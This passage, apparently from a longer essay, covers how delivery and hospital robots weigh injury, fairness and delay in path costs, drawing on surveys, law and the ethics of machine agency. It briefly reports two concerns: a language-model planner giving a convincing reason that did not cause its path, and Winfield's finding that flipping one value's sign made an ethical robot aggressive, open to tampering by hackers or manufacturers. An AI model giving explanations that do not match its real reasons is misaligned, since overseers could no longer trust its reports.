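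Brandão and colleagues tried the cell-by-cell version. Its path that found the most people reached around 33,000, about as many as the original method, but was about twice as unfair and favoured the young. They warn that such per-cell costs can steer a robot away from minority districts because those districts differ from the average. An engineer might also trust the result too much because the search comes with a guarantee.

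A badly chosen target can hurt everyone. When the team required equal numbers of men and women instead of the city's actual proportions, the drone found fewer of both. This is another case of levelling down, this time in who gets rescued. When the team corrected for ethnicity, the path was still skewed by age and gender. Correcting for one measured characteristic can leave bias in others unchanged or make it worse.

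Learning from people can also make a robot unfair. In *From Learning to Relearning*, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) argue that a robot trained to imitate human movement can reproduce discrimination as well as good manners, for instance by giving some pedestrians less room than others. It may even score highly for matching recorded human movement. They propose a second stage, "relearning", that detects and corrects harmful behaviour. However, checking whether a robot crowds disabled people more than others requires a record of which pedestrians were disabled, and Brandão and colleagues point out that collecting such data threatens privacy. A hospital, for example, may reasonably not want its delivery robot to keep a list of patients by age and ethnicity.

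### Injury as an operating expense

Money is an obvious common scale for these costs. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that scores delivery robots by profit per run. Each run earns $3.49 if the food arrives intact and on time. The simulator then subtracts the costs of electricity, repairs, refunds, property damage and pedestrian injuries. The robot is a 50 kg Segway E1 that carries popcorn along pavements across a 200 m by 200 m area.

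The injury charge for each contact is

$$C = K \sum_{a} P(a \mid \Delta v)\, D_a, \qquad K = \frac{50}{4536} \approx 0.011$$

where a is a grade on a medical scale of severity, P(a | Δv) is its probability given the change in velocity, and D_a is what an injury of that grade costs in a US study of road crashes. That cost is $8,487 for a minor injury, $60,464 for a moderate one and $261,200 for a serious one. It includes medical care, lost work, insurance and legal fees, with nothing for pain or for being afraid to go out afterwards. K is the robot's weight divided by 4,536 kg, the upper weight limit for the vehicles in the crash data.

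Multiplying by the discount K greatly reduces the cost of injuries, to about $94 for a minor one and about $670 for a moderate one. Breaking a pane of glass costs $300, more than three minor injuries.

A lighter robot should do less damage, but a penalty of about a hundredth of a vehicle's is hard to justify. The Munich planner uses a formula for colliding bodies in which a 50 kg robot changes the velocity of a 75 kg adult by 0.4 times the speed at which they meet, and a 4,536 kg vehicle changes it by 0.98 times that speed. The robot's effect is therefore about 41% of the vehicle's, not 1.1%. Injury doesn't rise in proportion to the change in velocity, so 41% isn't the right ratio for the penalty either. The injury probabilities also come from people inside cars, who have seat belts and airbags. Kim and colleagues call the penalty an approximation, and cite crash tests with somewhat heavier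 robots and similar devices that found a low risk of injury at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, but a higher risk at greater speeds and for vulnerable pedestrians.

They tested seven navigation programs over 100 deliveries each. Five of them are in the table, and the last column adds the injury charge back:

| Program | Delivered intact and on time | Injury charge per run ($) | Profit per run ($) | Profit if injuries cost nothing ($) |
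|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nav2, positioned by laser and GPS | 43% | 29.32 | −44.07 | −14.75 |
| Nav2, positioned by GPS only | 46% | 20.58 | −37.34 | −16.76 |
| CANVAS (learned from human drivers) | 70% | 14.38 | −28.40 | −14.02 |
| ViNT (learned) | 10% | 29.89 | −50.52 | −20.63 |
| NavDP (learned) | 0% | 9.30 | −15.75 | −6.45 |

All seven programs lost money, and would have done so even without a charge for injuries. The charge still matters for choosing between them, because Nav2 does better with GPS alone when injuries are charged for and with laser positioning when they are not.

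Kim and colleagues didn't calibrate the rate of simulated contacts against real deliveries, so it is not an estimate of how often real robots hurt people. When they ran CANVAS on a real robot eight times with pedestrians around, the robot hit nobody, but eight runs are far too few to show that it is safe.

NavDP lost the least money because it barely moved, covering an average of 11 m per run in nearly three minutes. The company would owe refunds for the late food, but CostNav assigns no cost to leaving a robot in the middle of the pavement, so Ackerman's complaint would not appear in the accounts.

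### What a spilled meal is worth

Counting injury in dollars has an advantage over the usual practice of scoring robots on how often they reach their destinations. It made injury the largest expense for most of the programs, and a manager who ignores a collision rate may still look at financial losses.

Problems arise when someone tries to lower the total cost. A spilled delivery costs $35.42 in refunds and lost fees. In the tests, Nav2 with GPS spoiled 29% of its deliveries, which Kim and colleagues attribute to abrupt manoeuvres around pedestrians. Suppose a swerve is certain to spill the popcorn but lowers the chance of a minor injury. At $94 an injury, swerving reduces the total cost only if it lowers that chance by more than 38 percentage points. At the undiscounted $8,487, a reduction of more than 0.42 points is enough. The discount for the robot's weight thus determines whether the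 robot should swerve to protect the pedestrian.

CostNav scores drives after they happen and doesn't steer the robot. But it invites other researchers to develop planners that are profitable by its score, and anyone who tunes a planner to that score will tune it to these prices. The score also lets intact popcorn offset a pedestrian's injury, though the pedestrian gains nothing from the popcorn. An engineer could prevent this trade by setting a separate limit on injury, as the Munich planner does with risk, and comparing profits only among planners that stay under the limit.

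### Adding the missing term

Adding a cost term or improving a sensor can help in all these cases, up to a point. For example, a robot that has to wait 30 seconds at a crossing might be able to wait on the kerb ramp or drive 2 m farther to wait out of everyone's way. If each second on the ramp is charged as 0.1 m of travel, staying costs 3 m and moving costs 2 m, so the robot moves. This charge is tiny and easy to program. Parity needs more than a charge on each cell, but Brandão and colleagues achieved it by scoring whole paths.

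The reply doesn't explain how anyone learns that a term is missing. Serve slowed its robots near bus shelters after the crashes. Ackerman published an essay, and Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in less than two weeks, so their cases were unusually hard to ignore. A robot's log of the Pittsburgh incident could easily look like an ordinary wait at a crossing, and a log of Chaney's collision would include a fail-safe stop that worked as designed. Someone who tuned the costs from such logs could conclude that both robots had behaved well.

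Complaints are an uncertain guide to harm. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots, and the official in charge of the programme told Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, that complaints about them are infrequent. The robots may seldom bother anyone, or people who have to go around one may not think it worth calling the city. In Glendale, also in California, a councillor told MyJoyOnline (*'We had to get out of the way'*) that he had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. The complaint figures would not include an encounter like that unless an onlooker reported it. Chaney received death threats after he spoke up, which may discourage others from complaining.

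Companies can look for harms before anyone suffers them. In *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026), Starship describes contacting disability organisations when it launches somewhere new, and lists the questions they raise, such as what happens when a robot and a wheelchair meet on a narrow path. Simulations like the Oxford one can also show who is left out before the robot is built. These methods depend on whom the company asks and which characteristics it simulates, but they are much better than waiting for a viral video. They will matter more as fleets grow. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* cites a forecast of 559,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide by 2035, up from 28,000 in 2025. If the forecast is right and nothing else changes, a harm that now occurs once a year would occur about every 18 days.

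### A moral step with the same sensors

A robot with explicit moral reasoning would mostly not have noticed these harms on its own in the case of the toddler, on his parents' account, or the glass. A principle about protecting children has no effect when the robot's description of the scene doesn't include a child. Moral reasoning also seems unlikely to have helped in Chaney's case, because the software already included the duty to give way and the mistake was in predicting where he would go. A moral step that used the same prediction would have approved the same move.

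Winfield's consequence engine simulates ten seconds ahead. In the kerb ramp case, it might have made the robot move, because it would have predicted that a person travelling in a straight line was about to run into the robot. Moving would have been right, but the reason for it would have been incomplete. If Ackerman had been waiting in the road for the robot to leave, the engine would have predicted no collision and would not have made the robot move, unless its simulator included traffic and the fact that wheelchairs can't climb kerbs.

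A vision-language model has a better chance of catching such harms because it may have learned what kerb ramps are for without anyone adding a rule. This advantage over a fixed list of costs weakens the strong claim that good path costs make explicit reasoning unnecessary. However, something still has to query the model at the right moment. Fang and colleagues' system queries it to choose among paths to drive on. A robot waiting for a green light isn't choosing a path, so the system might never query the model. A single camera image also can't show that a robot has visited one ward 14 times and another once. A moral reasoning step that judges each action separately would miss this too, as a path cost does, unless it had a record of past trips.

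Coco's delivery robots have to detect badly parked e-scooters and cars to get around them. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, April 2026) reported that the company would share data from its deliveries with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The robots can now report these obstacles to the app, and its users can mark them as cleared. A scooter across the pavement had always counted as an obstacle to the robot, but it counted as a hazard to blind pedestrians only after people decided to share the data.

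## Who sets the costs, and how a robot's choice is justified

Coco and BlindSquare made the decision about parked scooters between themselves, and many path costs are set in a similar way. An engineer or product team picks a number, and the people on the pavement find out later, if at all. A hospital that doesn't want to leave the choice to its robot supplier could ask the public, consult the law, or hold the robot to duties that people already owe each other. These approaches can conflict, and none of them determines every weight.

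### A robot at the lift

A robot carrying urgent mail reaches a lift that has room for either the robot or the person already there. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, used this case in an online survey, which its member AJung Moon describes in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). The survey had twelve versions, which varied whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was waiting outside or already in the lift, and whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair. Respondents ranked four behaviours: giving way, standing there doing nothing, telling the person to get out, and explaining the errand and asking whether the person was in a hurry.

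For urgent mail, respondents ranked asking as the most appropriate behaviour, whoever the person was and wherever they were. For ordinary mail, they wanted the robot to give way and ranked refusing to yield last. Oddly, they ranked doing nothing last for urgent mail even when the person was a wheelchair user already in the lift, so they considered telling that person to get out less bad than standing there in silence.

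Only eight people answered the survey, which the team called a pilot study. The team then used the respondents' rankings to train a program by trial and error, with the largest reward for the behaviour they found most appropriate and the largest penalty for the least appropriate. A PR2, a research robot with arms, used the trained program to choose its behaviour at a real lift.

Even with eight thousand respondents, rankings would provide little information for setting a cost function. Suppose the robot has to wait 60 seconds to give way. Respondents preferred giving way to refusing when the mail was ordinary, so the penalty for refusing must exceed the equivalent of 60 seconds of delay. But a penalty of 61 seconds fits that ranking as well as one of 6,000 seconds. If the lift is slow and the wait is five minutes, a robot with the lower penalty will refuse to give way, while one with the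 higher penalty will wait.

A planner that only compares paths can't produce the survey's most popular answer for urgent mail, because that answer isn't a path. Moon concludes that robots may need to communicate and negotiate more than they need a set of principles. That seems right for lifts, but the survey didn't settle what the robot should do if the person replies that they're in a hurry too.

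### Forty million answers about certain death

The best-known attempt to consult the public is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two outcomes of an unavoidable car crash and asked which they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The crashes varied in nine ways, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Each pair of outcomes differed in several of these ways at once, and the researchers estimated statistically how much each one affected people's choices.

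Participants worldwide most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old, according to MIT News. The preference for the young was weaker in an "eastern" group of countries that includes many in Asia. The researchers also found western and southern groups, but had too few participants from African countries to identify a group there.

Visitors to the site could not choose to treat both groups alike. Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain for *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* and gave about half of them that third option. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so.

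In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team argued that Bigman and Gray's wording made equal treatment more attractive, because the other two options contained the word "kill". The same policy could be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Support for equal treatment by age was about 80% with the first wording. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, gives 61.1%, apparently from the second.

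The team also had unpublished data from sliders on which 585,531 visitors could state their preferences directly, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Visitors still favoured the young, the larger group and people crossing legally. The most common answer on sex and fitness was equal treatment. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in the crash scenarios but chose equal treatment on the slider. Each slider started at an estimate based on that visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled answers towards those choices. However, the pattern was similar among visitors who moved the slider in question.

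How the question is asked therefore reverses the answer on status, and on age it decides whether most people want a preference at all. The preference for saving the larger group looks firmer, but the evidence for it is disputed. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report in a book that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's work wanted to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer suspects that the book reversed the figures and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. The reply by Awad and colleagues counts against him, since it describes the number of lives as the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer.

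Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, makes the more practical objection that current cars can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. A car that gave weight to social status would therefore be relying on guesses, even if millions of people had voted for that weighting.

### Asking about small risks instead

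Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied a choice closer to the one a planner makes. They showed 1,807 people in Germany an automated car between two other road users and let each person slide it left or right through 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. It became more likely as the car moved closer to either road user, and was least likely overall in the middle position.

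With one person in each of the other cars, participants left the automated car almost exactly in the middle. For each extra passenger on one side, they moved it about 2.2 positions away from that side, so with five people against one they moved it nearly nine. When participants imagined themselves inside the automated car, the shift was 1.6 positions per passenger, which was not a statistically significant difference. This surprised Krügel and Uhl, because in surveys about certain death people tend to want a car that protects its own passengers no matter what. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. But nobody in the survey was in real danger, and the researchers suggest repeating it with money at stake. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021),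 most participants programmed a car to save five pedestrians instead of its driver, but the perceived risk of injury affected the choice.

It is tempting to read a weight off those nine positions. Suppose the chance of hitting a car d positions away is proportional to e^(−kd), so that it falls by a constant proportion with each position. If there are n people on one side and one on the other, an empty car minimises expected deaths by moving

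$$\text{shift} = \frac{\ln n}{2k}$$

positions from the middle. With n = 5 and k = 0.1, the shift is about 8, close to what participants chose. With k = 0.02, it is about 40, and somebody who moves the car only nine positions is treating five lives as worth about 1.4 times one life. The same answer can therefore express very different weights, depending on how steep the person thought the risk was. Participants saw the probabilities as red bars. The survey is good evidence that people want severity to count, but much weaker evidence of how much.

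Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared the preferences of almost 11,000 people across eight countries and found them very similar. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability, and the wish for a car that puts its own passengers first disappeared. They conclude that countries could agree more easily about risk than about crashes. They may be right, but the German survey never varied age, which divided countries in the Moral Machine. If the international survey didn't vary it either, some of the agreement may come from leaving age out.

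Krügel and Uhl also propose training cars on the judgments of a representative sample, which they say could count as a consensus. They base this on contract theories, which justify imposing a risk only if the people affected have agreed to it. But averaging people's judgments doesn't secure their agreement, as the hospital corridor shows. Suppose nine members of staff would set the weight on closeness to the patient at 0.5, and the patient in the chair, the only one who can't step aside, would set it at 3. The median is 0.5 and the mean is 0.75. The robot takes the 28 m detour only if the weight is above 0.8, so with either value it drives past the patient.

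### What the law and standards require

Legislators can protect a minority from that kind of average. Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving, as Hölzer summarises it, requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

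For a cost function, the first requirement means including a term for harm. The priority for life means that no amount of saved property may outweigh a death in such an emergency, so the function can't simply add up property damage and injuries. The ban on personal characteristics rules out weights for age or sex, but both can still affect the result through the estimate of harm. An older pedestrian is more likely to die from the same impact, so a car with an accurate injury model would steer away from her and towards a younger one, even with no weight on age. It isn't obvious whether the ban covers this. A detector that misses more children than adults also treats people unequally, and Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much of this inequality they will accept.

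United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets a car swerve in an emergency only if doing so is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake harder than it can manage. These conditions are constraints, so a swerve that spares five people by hitting one fails the second condition, however low its total risk. The conditions are so hard to meet that Hölzer, like Davnall, wants cars to brake by default.

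Guidance on everyday driving is less precise. The European Commission's 2020 expert report, whose recommendations also informed the Munich planner, recommends that automated cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users. According to Krügel and Uhl, it also stresses that cars constantly redistribute risk as they pursue safety and equality. An engineer could adapt a car's behaviour by putting a higher weight on cyclists or widening the minimum distance, but would still have to find the number. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules aim at the absence of "unreasonable" risk, mostly to life and limb, while the German ordinance on autonomous driving alternates between that aim and the absence of any risk. The first standard requires a limit like the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, while the second,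 taken literally, would rule out every trajectory on which the car moves.

These road rules don't cover a robot in a hospital corridor. The main international safety standard for robots of that kind is ISO 13482. Its second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, due to replace the 2014 edition. It bases safety requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, which a planner would most naturally treat as limits on speed and distance. An earlier draft, circulated for comment as ISO's *Robotics* (2024), set no requirements for service robots in road traffic, so a delivery robot that crosses streets would need other rules for that part of its trip.

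Another standard, the British guide BS 8611, adds ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy to the physical ones. It gives designers guidance but no weights for a robot's path costs. A robot could comply with a standard on physical contact and still cut in front of people waiting in a queue.

### Duties that drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, thinks the answer for cars already exists in traffic law and a century of court decisions. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes a proposal he developed with Ford. Under this proposal, a car owes every road user a duty of care, which it meets by obeying traffic law except when it must break the law to avoid a collision. It may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way, but it may not speed just because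 other drivers do.

If a cyclist runs a red light, the car still owes that cyclist a duty of care and must do everything physically possible to avoid a collision without endangering anyone else. Gerdes wants the car to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving others. The car never compares lives, so it would not sacrifice someone who is following the rules on the basis of such a comparison.

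A planner could follow Gerdes's proposal with ranked rules. It would rule out endangering uninvolved people, then put avoiding a collision above obeying the traffic code, and obeying the code above saving travel time. The Munich planner instead gives less weight to risks faced by people who break traffic rules. Under Gerdes's proposal, those people keep their full claim to protection, but the planner can't endanger a bystander to protect them.

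Even on the road, legal duties don't settle every case. A tree may fall or the brakes may fail without anybody having broken a duty, which leaves no one to resolve the conflict with. In the motorway example, every position within the lane is legal, so traffic law doesn't settle whether the car should move towards the small car and away from the truck. Gerdes reduces the duty of care to a few simple rules, such as a safe following distance and a "reasonable and prudent speed". Somebody still has to turn "reasonable" into metres per second, and choosing that number means trading danger against delay, as setting any weight does.

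His proposal has far fewer rules to draw on indoors. People and companies owe a duty of care there too, but no highway code specifies who gives way outside a lift or how close a trolley may pass to a chair. Pavements are similar, because pedestrians mostly settle who gives way with glances and small steps aside. The robot that stopped on a kerb ramp in Pittsburgh needed a rule about keeping ramps clear, which a duty to avoid collisions wouldn't have supplied.

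Hospitals can write such rules, however. A one-page policy could require that beds go first, that robots wait outside an occupied lift, and that they never pass within a metre of a seated patient. It would do part of what traffic law does on the road, and the most important numbers would no longer be set by whoever last tuned the software. Patients and porters could help to write it, which seems a better use of public judgment than asking strangers to rank deaths. The weights would then be needed only for choices the rules leave open.

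### Describing a route afterwards

Even if a hospital chooses the costs carefully, someone will eventually ask why the robot did what it did. The simplest way to answer is to describe the route. Manuela Veloso's group developed a way for the CoBots to narrate their routes in more or less detail, depending on what the listener wanted. The hospital robot might tell a nurse, "I came along the main corridor and arrived on time", and give a technician the length, speed and closest distance to a person for each stretch of corridor.

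The nurse's version leaves out the patient. The omission isn't a lie, but whoever sets the default level of detail decides whether anyone on the ward learns that the robot passed 40 cm from someone's chair. Even the longest narration covers only what happened, and people who complain usually want to know why the robot did that instead of something else.

Martim Brandão, who led the Oxford drone study, has also worked on answering this kind of question. The method takes the path that the person expected and searches for the smallest change to the costs that would have made it the cheapest:

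$$\min_{w'} \lVert w' - w \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}_{w'}(\text{expected path}) \leq \text{cost}_{w'}(\pi) \ \text{ for every path } \pi$$

Here w is the full set of the robot's weights and w′ is the altered set. Planning finds a path from given weights, and the explanation reverses this by finding weights from a given path.

### Why the robot passed so close

Suppose a patient asks why the robot didn't swing wide around her chair. The cost of a path is its length in metres, plus 0.5 times the closeness penalty, plus 0.5 for each metre driven on the left of the corridor. The last term is included because the hospital wants its robots to keep right.

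| Path | Length (m) | Closeness penalty | Metres on the left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the chair | 20 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Swing wide | 21 | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| Detour | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The total cost of swinging wide was 1 higher than that of driving straight past. The two costs become equal if the weight on closeness exceeds the weight on keeping right by one-sixth. Raising the closeness weight from 0.5 to 0.67 would achieve that, and so would lowering the keep-right weight from 0.5 to 0.33. The smallest combined change moves each weight by about 0.08, to 0.58 for closeness and 0.42 for keeping right. The detour still has the highest cost in all three cases.

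This answer is useful, and an engineer couldn't easily guess it from watching the robot. The extra metre of driving mattered much less than the rule about keeping right, which adds 3 to the cost of swinging wide. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether the hospital gives too little weight to patients or too much to tidy traffic. The "smallest" change also depends on the units. If the software recorded driving on the left in feet, the same formula would divide the correction differently between the two weights.

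The method can also show that the weights were not at fault. If the robot never detected the patient, both closeness penalties were 0, and the costs were 20 for driving straight and 24 for swinging wide. No weight on closeness would have changed the choice. Removing the keep-right penalty would not have changed it either, because the wide path was longer. An investigator should then look at the sensors. The method works only if the robot stored the costs it was using at that moment, and a robot that replans every second soon accumulates a lot of them.

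### Whether "it was cheapest" is a justification

A hospital can't show a patient that its robot's path was acceptable by saying that the path had the lowest cost. That statement is true, and it may be a complete account of the cause, but it would be true of any path the robot took, under any weights. It would still be true if the engineers had set the weight on patients to zero, or had made it negative so that the robot sought patients out.

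To justify the path, the hospital has to defend the weights. It could say that staff collide less often when robots keep right, that this protects patients too, and that the ward agreed to the rule. The patient can dispute each of these claims. She may point out that the corridor was empty, so keeping right protected nobody. The contrastive explanation identifies which weight they disagree about, but they still have to argue over whether it is justified.

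Saying that a robot took the lowest-cost path can work as shorthand for a justification if the weights have some authority. Similarly, a clerk who says "those are the rules" has given a reason of sorts if the rules cover the case and were made by people entitled to make them. A robot's weights can have this authority if a hospital has published, discussed and approved them. But the shorthand doesn't justify the robot's choice in a situation nobody foresaw, because nobody approved that outcome.

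A robot that uses explicit moral reasoning can give the patient a principle instead of a total, but somebody also typed in the values behind that principle, so she can ask the same questions about them. Language models carry a different risk, since the system from Fang and colleagues may give an excellent-sounding reason that didn't cause its choice of path. One check is to remove whatever the reason mentions from the scene. If the stated reason for going wide was the patient, and the robot still goes wide when the chair is empty, the reason didn't explain the path.

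Goodall thinks the public might accept a car that edges towards smaller vehicles if its developers are open about how it divides risk and can justify this coherently. He suggests asking whether the people exposed to the risk benefit from it, had a say in it, and have the relevant information, and whether whoever decides benefits from other people's exposure. The patient in the corridor benefits a little, since some of the medicine is hers, but she had no say in the weights, and the hospital that chose them saves money on porters. The hospital could at least put up a notice by the lift giving the closest distance at which its robots may pass, the name of whoever set it, and a number to call.

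## Whether following a low-cost path counts as acting ethically

Suppose three hospital robots each take the 28 m detour. The first has a weight of 1 on closeness because its engineer wanted to spare patients. The second has the same weight because the supplier was losing contracts over complaints. The third misclassified a drip stand as a wall across the corridor. None of them disturbs the patient, so the behaviour is acceptable in all three cases, although nobody should rely on the third robot. Whether any of the robots acted morally is a separate question, and for a human porter the answer would depend partly on his reasons.

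### Four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds, which Winfield summarises on Robohub. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose effects people can judge as good or bad, such as a knife. An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid bad effects, like the blunt plastic knife in an airline meal. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor says it has general principles that it adjusts or interprets to fit different situations. A full ethical agent makes moral judgments and can justify them, and Winfield knows of none except adult humans of sound mind.

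The corridor robot looks like an implicit agent. Winfield puts robots that stop when someone walks in front of them in that category, and keeping away from a patient seems similar. But the definition depends on the designer's intent. If the engineer chose w = 1 only because it made the robot's movements look smooth, the same program is just an impact agent. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's scheme still has regulatory value now that the EU has an AI Act. An inspector would struggle to apply a category that depends on an engineer's intent.

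The Munich planner is harder to classify. Its designers took its terms for equality and for the worst-off from moral philosophy, and it applies them to traffic scenes that nobody listed in advance, which fits Moor's description of an explicit agent fairly well. However, the program has no concept of fairness and would drive the same way if someone deleted the word "equality" from the code. The same is true of Lindner and colleagues' permissibility tests, which would still reject the same plans if a programmer renamed "bad" facts "type 7" facts.

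Winfield classifies his own robot as an explicit ethical agent because it predicts consequences and uses ethical rules to choose between actions. The Munich planner does much the same, so by his criteria it should be explicit too. Planners with path costs can therefore be either implicit or explicit agents, so this distinction doesn't separate them from robots with a moral reasoning step.

The word "agent" may also mislead. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues against Moor that the weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. If that is right, only the people who built and bought the hospital's robots acted morally or immorally, not the robots themselves.

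### The sociopathic soldier

The argument that good behaviour isn't enough comes from a debate about autonomous weapons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made it in a 2015 paper that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in hurting people, but never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion and follows the rules about sparing civilians and limiting force, though not for moral reasons.

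Many people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to war. Purves and his colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like him, so anyone who objects to the soldier should object to the weapon. Their principle is that whoever makes life-and-death decisions must act for the right reasons. They add that a motive can change what an act is. Giving Mary flowers is generous if done to cheer her up, but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous. Simpson (2024) rejects the argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, but summarises it as applying even to weapons that make moral decisions as well as people do.

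One objection is that results matter more than motives. The philosopher John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) compares a soldier with sound moral judgment, who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgment and picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 targets, choosing the soldier would mean 150 more wrongful attacks, which is a terrible amount of harm to accept for the sake of better motives.

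Real soldiers also act from hatred or fear. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) therefore argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. A hospital porter might push a trolley too close to a patient who had been rude to him. A robot doesn't bear grudges, but it can repeat the prejudices of the people whose movements it learned to imitate.

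Purves and his colleagues tried to exempt driverless cars, arguing that the cars have peaceful purposes and will seldom make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki finds neither reason convincing, because a defensive war can also protect civilians and because the comparison should count only wrongful killings, which narrows the gap between weapons and cars. Both reasons apply better to a linen robot, which has a peaceful purpose and rarely makes lethal decisions. Even so, Purves and his colleagues want "a high bar" for any artificial intelligence that makes morally serious decisions, and think it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it.

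Dombrovszki's most useful reply for hospitals is that commanders bear the responsibility in an army, so it may be enough for them to give their orders with the right intention. Two of the original three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, have since moved in a similar direction. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker argue that the wrong lies with the person who deploys a machine that can't understand the value of human life. On this view, the motives that matter in the corridor are those of the engineer who wanted to spare patients and the supplier who wanted to keep its contracts.

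### Whether programmed principles do any better

Suppose the sociopath checks every order against a card with the test of double effect printed on it. He now applies a moral principle, but he still doesn't care whether anyone gets hurt. The same is true of a robot with a permissibility test in its software. Winfield accepts this about his own robot, which he calls an "ethical zombie". In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he says it behaves ethically "not because it chooses to but because it's programmed to do so". The right-reasons argument therefore gives no ground for preferring explicit moral reasoning to path costs.

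Both designs can act for reasons in a weaker sense, in which a fact is the robot's reason if the robot would have behaved differently without it. The first hospital robot took the detour because the patient was there, and the patient's presence also made the detour considerate. Likewise, the double-effect program rejects the plan to wake the child with a buzzer because waking the child is a means to the goal.

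This weaker sense has practical consequences. Li and Okhrin's selfish car, for example, was fairly safe for other people only because it was protecting itself. Similarly, a delivery robot might avoid people's ankles only because collisions damage its casing. Once the company fitted a rubber bumper, nothing in the robot's cost function would make it avoid them. An inspector could have found this problem before the bumper was fitted by reading the cost function, but would have judged the robot considerate after only watching it drive.

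Purves and his colleagues also object that no list of rules can capture moral judgment. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The objection applies to a hand-written cost function as much as to a list of principles, since both are codes. Danaher replies that machine learning might avoid the problem, because a program can infer its own principles from many sample cases. If so, the objection is weaker against costs learned from people's behaviour than against hand-written moral rules.

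### Whether to build moral machines at all

If a moral step doesn't give a robot better motives, the case for adding one has to rest on its benefits to people. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examine the usual reasons for building such machines, including preventing harm, winning public trust and learning more about human morality. They find none of these good enough, and argue that companies should not sell artificial moral agents until someone offers better reasons. A robot can work where moral questions arise without having to decide them, and preventing harm may need only good safety engineering.

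Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* that there are strong reasons to continue developing these machines responsibly. Rather than argue for or against all moral machines, they would ask which kind is appropriate for which purpose and setting. This seems the better question, since a linen robot and a robot that looks after someone with dementia need very different abilities. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins's answer may still be the right one for the linen robot.

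The case for moral machines is stronger for more capable systems. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgments. This doesn't apply to a robot that only carries linen, because that robot isn't generally intelligent. It might begin to apply if the hospital gave the robot a general-purpose model and told it to find useful things to do.

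Winfield built an ethical robot and then turned against the idea. He called his 2025 talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, and he had already published serious doubts in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). His doubts arose from an experiment in which his colleague Dieter Vanderelst took a robot that helped a stand-in for a human and made it competitive or aggressive by slightly changing how it calculated a single value. He only had to reverse the sign of that value to make the robot aggressive.

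Winfield saw three dangers in this. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits users, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and a hacker could alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of cars. He considered hacking the most serious danger and doubted that encryption would stop a determined attacker. He thought robots with explicit ethics are uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control so much of their behaviour.

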